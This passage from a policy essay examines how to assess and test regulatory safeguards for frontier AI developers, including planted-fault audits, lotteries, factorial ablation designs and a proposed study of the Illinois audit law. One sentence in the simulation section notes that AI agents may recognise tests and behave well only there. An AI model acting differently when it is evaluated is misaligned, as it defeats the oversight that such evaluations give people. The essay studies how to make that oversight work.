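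The European Commission replied that all three cases had been urgent. A full assessment takes more than a year on average, and some of the sustainability duties were about to apply to many more companies. The Commission also argued that Parliament and the Council should judge whether they have enough evidence, and that they had shown they had enough by adopting the proposals or bringing them close to adoption. That inference is doubtful, because lawmakers can pass a law for political reasons while wishing they knew more. The complainants pointed out that Parliament had felt the need to commission its own assessments of the smuggling proposals.

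The Commission promised to record and explain future exemptions, set clearer criteria for urgency, and publish its supporting analysis within three months of a proposal. The European Ombudsman closed the cases on June 23, 2026, welcoming the reply but finding it too vague to show whether the promises would solve the problem. The criteria the Commission had published by then included "political context", which could cover almost anything. The inquiry dealt with procedure, so it did not establish whether any of the three proposals was a mistake. It also did not examine the Digital Omnibus.

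### Why logs and reports are easy to cut

A company can calculate the labor cost of a log or a report by multiplying the hours its staff spend on it by their wage. The benefit is harder to measure because much of it may come only after an incident and go to people outside the company, such as a victim who can prove a claim or a competitor that fixes the same fault before it hurts anyone.

If officials treat a benefit they can't measure as zero, every requirement fails the test, and the analysis only ranks the requirements by cost. For example, each of the developer's four components has a cost equivalent to 0.03 of harm. A review that counted only costs would recommend dropping all four to save 0.12, although harm would rise by 0.92.

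Officials can also make the opposite mistake of keeping a report that nobody reads, because its defenders can always describe an incident in which it might have been useful. Companies' complaints about paperwork are evidence too, especially when several laws require the same information in different forms. Merging two identical reports saves money at almost no risk. The bias matters most when officials use the same method to assess a duplicate form and a safeguard that has no duplicate.

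### How accurate are the estimates?

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three. One reason was that the rules had less effect than regulators had expected, partly because not everyone complied. In such cases regulators had probably overestimated the benefits too, so an overestimated cost doesn't prove that a rule was more worthwhile than forecast. The comparison covers whole rules, so it can't show how well regulators predict the effect of a single requirement.

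According to Niestadt, the Commission acknowledged in a 2025 staff document that several AI Act compliance costs might be higher than it had estimated in 2021. This was still a forecast, because the high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone.

Governments rarely evaluate laws after adopting them. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, scores how well its members do this. In 2024 the average score for primary laws, those that a parliament passes, was 1.34 out of 4, up from 0.89 in 2014. The score is the sum of four parts, each worth at most 1: methods (0.36), how systematically countries evaluate their laws (0.36), transparency (0.37) and quality control (0.25). Only seven of the 38 countries require periodic evaluation of all primary laws, and 14 have no such requirement at all.

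These scores measure a country's procedures, so a high score doesn't guarantee that its evaluations are right. The EU did better than most, with at least 2 out of 4. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also delays most of the evidence about whether they work. When the Commission evaluates the Act in 2029, as planned, it will have at most about two years of experience with the high-risk rules for listed uses and less than a year and a half with those for products.

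### Reviewing one requirement at a time

Reviewers can assess a single requirement by calculating how large its benefit must be to justify its cost, without putting a price on every benefit. The Commission's estimate implies that dropping registration would save 1,485 companies €100 each a year. Suppose that authorities checked the entries and found one wrongly exempted system for every 500. Each discovery would then cost companies €50,000. Registration would be worth keeping if correcting such a system prevented, on average, harm worth more than €50,000 plus the cost of the checks. People can reasonably debate whether correcting a system that screens job applicants or decides who gets welfare payments would prevent that much harm.

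To justify their estimated costs, the literacy duty would have to prevent 1,500 times as much harm in total as the registration duty. The literacy duty therefore deserves far more scrutiny, and a small trial of staff training could be worth the money. An elaborate study of the registration duty might cost more than the duty does.

The calculation also shows what a requirement depends on. If nobody at the authority reads the register, it leads to no discoveries, and the duty cannot be justified however much a discovery would be worth. Removing the duty would then do no harm, but giving an official time to read the entries might do more good. Officials would have to compare both options with leaving the duty as it is, because removing a useless register saves little and the benefits of a working one may be larger.

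Reviewers would also have to assess the proposed cuts together. The Omnibus proposal would have removed the duty to register exempt systems and companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. A poorly trained team is more likely to classify its system wrongly, and without the register outsiders are less likely to notice. If each duty partly compensates for the loss of the other, separate estimates would understate the harm of removing both.

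## How could one requirement on frontier AI developers be tested fairly?

A break-even calculation shows how much benefit a requirement must deliver to justify its costs, but finding out whether it delivers that much requires a test. The obvious test is to lift the requirement for half of the frontier developers, keep it for the rest and count serious incidents, but this would take more than two centuries because there are so few developers and such incidents are so rare. Other tests can finish within a few years, but they measure something narrower than harm.

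### A trial that would take 228 years

Suppose a developer that follows the requirement has a 2% chance of a serious incident in any year, and lifting the requirement raises this to 4%. With the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of firm-years needed in each group (one firm-year is one developer observed for one year) is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

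where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For risks of 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140. With five developers in each group, the trial would last 228 years.

A three-year trial of the same ten developers would have 15 firm-years in each group. It would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if lifting the requirement raised the yearly risk from 2% to almost 50%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that firm-years are independent, when in fact developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods.

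The full trial would also be indefensible. It would end with about 46 serious incidents in the group without the requirement and about 23 in the other, so the researchers would have allowed about 23 extra incidents to show that the requirement prevents them. Medical researchers can stop a trial early if one group does clearly worse, but here the first incident might already be irreversible, and the people it hurt would never have agreed to take part. Lifting a safeguard in live use is easier to justify when a failure would do limited, repairable damage.

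### Three states and the same few companies

Comparing California, New York and Illinois would not reveal whether independent audits make AI models safer, because a developer trains one model and sells it in all three states. Only Illinois will require an independent audit, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as otherwise very similar. But if the Illinois audits made a model safer, Californians would benefit too, and the comparison would show no difference even if the audits had halved the risk. Spillovers distorted part of the result in the SEC's short-sale pilot, but here they could hide the whole effect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats the three laws as parts of one coherent compliance regime, and developers' lawyers will treat them in roughly the same way.

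The difference between the states isn't random either. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature first passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

Timing also makes a fair test harder. The governor of Illinois signed the law on July 6, 2026, almost 18 months before the audits start. If developers improve their practices during 2027 to prepare, a comparison of 2027 with 2028 will understate the audits' effect. A temporary suspension would also understate the effect of permanent repeal, because a developer that expects the requirement to return will probably keep its compliance staff and routines.

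### The evidence so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited". There is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show how much these practices reduce risk, or even how consistently companies follow them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders have done little to check compliance, and there are no standardized external audits. An earlier study found that companies had kept some of their voluntary commitments much better than others. In February 2026, a month after California's SB 53 took effect, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess the effects of such laws.

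They also explain that several layers of safeguards can protect better than any single layer, because one can stop what another misses. This works well only if the layers tend to miss different things, which testers can check without removing any layer.

### Planting faults

In a planted-fault test, testers slip a known fault into normal work and see who catches it. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the agency's investigators set up shell companies, forged a license for radioactive material and sent copies to two vendors. Both vendors sold them the material, and the amount could cause billions of dollars of damage in a dirty bomb. The investigators refused the deliveries, and the material was returned safely.

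Two attempts are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Both ended in a sale, but that result is compatible with vendors accepting as few as 16% of forged licenses. The sales do prove that a forged license can get past a vendor. According to White (2016) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a fake company in an earlier test applied for a real license three times and got one. Refusing such applications more often would achieve little while vendors accept forgeries, so the two checks are complementary. Finding the weakness didn't fix it, and both of GAO's recommendations were still open in March 2026.

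A forensic laboratory in Houston routinely tests its analysts with samples disguised as ordinary casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that a separate quality division prepares samples with known answers, invents a suspect and an offense, and submits the samples through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 samples, and analysts recognized only 51 as tests. Secrecy matters because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested, a concern that *Blind testing in firearms* also raises. In a 1977 study, laboratories made more errors on samples they believed were ordinary work than on announced tests.

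For an AI developer, the testers would plant faults in release files and give every file to both the auditor and the executive, neither of whom sees the other's verdict. With the catch rates used earlier, 100 faults would give roughly this result:

| | Executive catches it | Executive misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor catches it | 48 | 12 |
| Auditor misses it | 32 | 8 |

The auditor alone caught 12 of the faults, so those 12 would have got through without an audit. The audit's leave-one-out value is therefore 0.12, the same as before, although nobody has removed anything. If the two reviewers shared blind spots as in the earlier variant, that number of faults would drop to 6. A test with about 85 faults has an 80% chance of detecting blind spots of that size. To measure the log's value, the testers could give a second audit team the same files without the log.

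The estimate assumes that the executive would read just as carefully if the audit didn't exist. It also leaves out deterrence and covers only the kinds of fault the testers thought of. Finally, a check may catch a larger share of faults while it is being tested than it otherwise would. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis in which blind testing cut error rates by up to 46%.

Planted faults must never reach the public. The Houston laboratory registers its staff's fingerprints under false names, but only in a local database, and it keeps test samples out of the national DNA database. A developer should likewise plant faults only in copies of files and systems, and keep a sealed list of them so that somebody can remove every fault before a release, including any that nobody caught.

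### Drawing lots for the starting date

A regulator can apply a new requirement to every developer eventually but choose by lottery which ones start first. Of ten developers, five might start one January and the other five the next. The second five would be the comparison group for that year. Researchers can then calculate the difference in outcomes between the two groups for each of the 252 ways the lottery could have divided the developers, and see how often chance alone would have produced a difference at least as large as the actual one.

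Both groups are compared in the same year, so general progress in AI affects them alike, which is a big advantage over comparing one year with the next. But developers in the second group know their date and may prepare early, and ten developers are far too few for a count of serious incidents to be informative. The legislature would also have to authorize the lottery, given the court decision against the SEC's fee pilot.

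### Removing groups in a simulation

Testers can remove as many safeguards as they like from an isolated copy of a developer's systems. A mechanism with ten components has 1,024 possible combinations, but testing the full package, then removing each component alone and each pair together, takes only 56 tests. Removing pairs reveals any component whose loss matters only when one particular backup is also missing.

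Starting with larger groups can be even quicker, because if removing five components together makes no difference, the testers learn something about all five from one test. If harm rises, they split the group and test again. Removing a group can also make no difference because one component reduces harm and another increases it by the same amount, so a costly group that shows no effect still deserves a closer look.

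Simulations leave out most of the ways people adapt, and AI agents may not behave in them as they normally would. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. If an agent behaves well because it has recognized the simulation, every control on it will look unnecessary.

### Eight combinations out of sixteen

When even a simulation is too expensive to run in every combination, testers can use a fractional factorial design, which tests a carefully chosen part of them. For the developer's four components, a half-size design uses the eight combinations with an even number of components:

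| Components in place | Harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Audit and log | 0.40 |
| Audit and sign-off | 0.45 |
| Audit and disclosure | 0.90 |
| Log and sign-off | 0.50 |
| Log and disclosure | 1.00 |
| Sign-off and disclosure | 0.20 |
| All four | 0.08 |

Each component is present in four rows and absent in four, so its average effect is the difference between the average results of those two groups. For the audit, this difference is 0.22, close to the 0.24 from all sixteen combinations. The effects of the log and the sign-off are also within 0.03 of their values from all sixteen.

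The catch is in the interactions. To estimate the one between the audit and the log, the testers add the average harm with only the audit of the two to the average with only the log, then subtract the averages with both and with neither:

0.675 + 0.75 − 0.24 − 0.60 = 0.585

The same calculation for the sign-off and the disclosure is

0.475 + 0.95 − 0.14 − 0.70 = 0.585

The two answers must match, because the rows in which the audit and the log are both present or both absent are also the rows in which the sign-off and the disclosure are both present or both absent. Across all sixteen combinations, the average interactions are 0.34 and 0.25. Both are real, but the half-size design gives their sum as the estimate for each. A tester who saw 0.585 couldn't tell whether the audit needs the log, the sign-off needs the disclosure, or both.

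The design also estimates the disclosure's average effect as 0.04 instead of 0.12, because it mixes that effect with the three-way interaction of the other components. Analyzing the logarithm of harm fixes this error, since the example has no three-way interactions on the ratio scale, but the two pairs remain mixed together.

Testing two more combinations, the full package without the audit (0.20) and the full package without the log (0.18), separates them. With two rows already in the table, these results give an interaction between the audit and the log of 0.18 + 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.10. A company thinking of dropping either component would want these two leave-one-out tests anyway.

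### Keeping a report sealed

An audit requirement can be tested by delaying the audit's findings for some releases. The auditor examines every release as usual. For a randomly chosen half, the executive gets the report at once. For the other half, the report stays sealed until the executive has written down a provisional decision. The executive then reads the report and makes the final decision. This is safer than secretly replacing a real audit with an inert one, which would deceive everyone who relies on it.

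The provisional decisions show what the executive would have approved without the auditor's findings, while every final decision still benefits from them. The executive may take less care over a decision that doesn't count, which would make the report look more valuable than it is. The auditor visits in both cases, so the comparison again doesn't measure deterrence.

### Counting something more common

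Measuring a proxy outcome, such as near misses or broken rules, can make a trial much shorter. Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as serious incidents, and lifting a requirement doubles both. About 12 firm-years of observation per group would then be enough, which would take less than two and a half years with five developers in each group.

But a component can improve a proxy while making the real outcome worse. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, enrolled patients after the drugs had suppressed their irregular heartbeats. Of the 755 who then took one of two drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

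An audit might similarly reduce the number of missing signatures while safety engineers spend their time collecting them. Reported near misses are also a flawed measure, because a company that gets better at noticing them will seem more dangerous. If the number affects its reputation, the company also has a reason to count fewer of them.

Developers already share some of the information such a test would need. According to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, companies share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The time a developer takes to repair a weakness would be a better proxy than the number of weaknesses it shares, because sharing is voluntary. Researchers usually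 validate a proxy by checking whether it has predicted the real outcome in the past, but there have been too few serious incidents involving frontier AI to do this. Testers should therefore use several proxies with different flaws and be suspicious if only one improves.

### A plan for the Illinois audits

Illinois will require both a published framework and an annual audit from January 1, 2028. Large developers will already have a framework because California has required one since 2026, so the main change for them on that date will be the audit. This overlap between the laws ruins a comparison between states, but it makes the audit's effect easier to separate from the framework's when comparing developers before and after that date.

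That comparison needs a record of 2027, and someone has to start keeping it now. The state's own figures won't be enough. Most critical safety incidents under the Act involve death or injury, so the count may well be zero both before and after. The Act, as the Illinois General Assembly wrote it, also exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first yearly report, due by January 1, 2029, will contain only anonymous totals. The state emergency management agency or a university with access to developers' records could collect the following for each developer:

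- the share of a random sample of the framework's commitments that the developer kept, as judged by someone other than its auditor;
- the number of days between discovering that a safeguard had failed and repairing it;
- the share of unusual events that an investigator can reconstruct from the records;
- the hours that staff spend on the audit;
- every version of the published framework.

The last item is needed because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer can raise its score by promising less. The Act requires a developer to publish any material change and a justification within 30, days, so outsiders can count the promises it removes. If compliance rises from 70% to 95% after a developer has deleted its hardest commitments, the audit may have made things worse.

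Several comparisons will be available, none of them clean:

| Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The same developers in 2027 and 2028 | Their models and staff change too, and they may prepare early |
| Developers above and below $500 million in revenue | The framework duty also starts at that line, so this tests both duties together |
| Developers that become large later, before and after their first audit | They are growing fast, which changes their risks |
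| Parts of one framework that get a closer examination, chosen by lot, and the other parts | Work on one part may improve the others |

The fourth is the only one that uses a lottery, and it needs no change to the law. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as securing model weights and responding to incidents. An auditor can't examine all ten in equal depth, and could draw lots each year to choose the five that get the most attention. The developer must not know the result in advance. A year later, a separate reviewer would look for lapses in all ten topics, and comparing the two groups would show the effect of closer examination. With six large developers, the test would cover 60 topics a year, rather than comparing just six companies. If half of the topics not drawn had a serious lapse, one year of data would be enough to reliably detect a fall to 18% among the drawn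 topics, and three years would be enough to detect a fall to 30%. These figures assume that the topics are independent, so the real test would be somewhat weaker.

Planted faults would show whether the auditors can find anything. Suitable ones include:

- a safety evaluation that the developer ran on an older version of the model than the one in the release file;
- a safeguard that the framework describes as active but that is switched off in the copy the auditor inspects;
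- an access record showing that someone without permission copied model weights;
- a risk assessment with a date later than the decision it was supposed to inform.

The testers should mix the faulty files with clean ones, because an auditor who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Twenty faults at each of six developers would measure a catch rate of 60% to within about nine percentage points. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. That body would be well placed to run the test. The developer's board would have to know about the test. The Act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so it would be wise to get the attorney general's written agreement first.

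Nobody should judge audits in general by the first year's results. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the Act describes doesn't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and describes the two highest as not yet feasible. Audits at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor, while those at the highest can rule out serious deception. Researchers should record the level of each audit, since a poor result at the lowest level would be weak evidence about deeper audits.

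A federal law might also end the study early. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill in Congress that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. If it passed and covered the Illinois Act, the audit requirement might end along with other state duties, and nobody could attribute a later change to the audit alone.

### Who should have to prove what?

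Even a well-designed test may leave a component's value uncertain. The decision to keep or remove it then often depends on who has the burden of proof.

One reason to place the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard is that dropping a useful audit might contribute to an irreversible disaster, while keeping a useless one wastes money every year until somebody corrects the error. Another is that developers hold most of the evidence. They have a reason to share their records of near misses if they must justify a removal, but to withhold them if the regulator must justify every requirement.

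On the other hand, if a conclusive trial takes 228 years, requiring proof before a rule can be removed makes the rule effectively permanent. Requirements would pile up and compete for the same few safety engineers. Some would do harm, as when someone signs a document without reading it and the signature makes everyone else less careful. Bengio and colleagues describe both dangers as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

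Dividing the burden of proof would be fairer. The defenders of a component should have to show that it does its own job, which they can do within months. For example, an audit should catch planted faults, and a log should let investigators reconstruct events. If an audit misses all of 50 planted faults, it probably catches fewer than 6% of faults of that kind, and the developer or the state should repair or drop it. Once a component has passed, those who want to remove it should have to show that another component does the same job, by testing what gets through when only the other one is in place.

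If the answer is still unclear, the decision can rest on a comparison of costs. Let q be the probability that the component reduces harm, B the harm it would prevent in a year if it does, and C its yearly cost. It is worth keeping if

q × B > C

Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and, if it works, cuts the yearly risk of a $1 billion disaster from 4% to 2%. B is $20 million, so the audit is worth keeping as long as q, the chance that it works, is above 10%. A three-year trial with ten developers would almost certainly find no significant difference whether or not the audit works, so its result should hardly change q. People can always inflate B by imagining a worse disaster, which is another reason to make them pass the first test before anyone does this calculation.

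When a component passes, the regulator should set a date for its next review and state what evidence would change the decision. If the component's failure would do only limited, repairable harm, the regulator can suspend it for some randomly chosen developers, deciding beforehand what would lead to its reinstatement. The regulator should be more cautious about removing logs and incident reports than their own costs and benefits suggest, because without them nobody may notice that removing another component was a mistake.
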